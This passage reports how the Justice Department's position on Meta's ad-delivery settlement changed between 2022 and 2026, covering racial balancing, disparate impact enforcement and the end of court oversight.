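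The Justice Department's position has changed a lot since the settlement. In 2022 it wanted Meta to bring the racial make-up of an ad's viewers closer to a target. In its 2026 opinion, it warns against racial balancing and cites the Supreme Court's caution in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a housing case, that court orders with racial targets may raise constitutional questions. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* lists the federal housing department among the agencies that have since rejected or stepped back from disparate impact. The settlement provided for court oversight only until 27 June 2026, so its targets no longer bind Meta unless a court extended that period.
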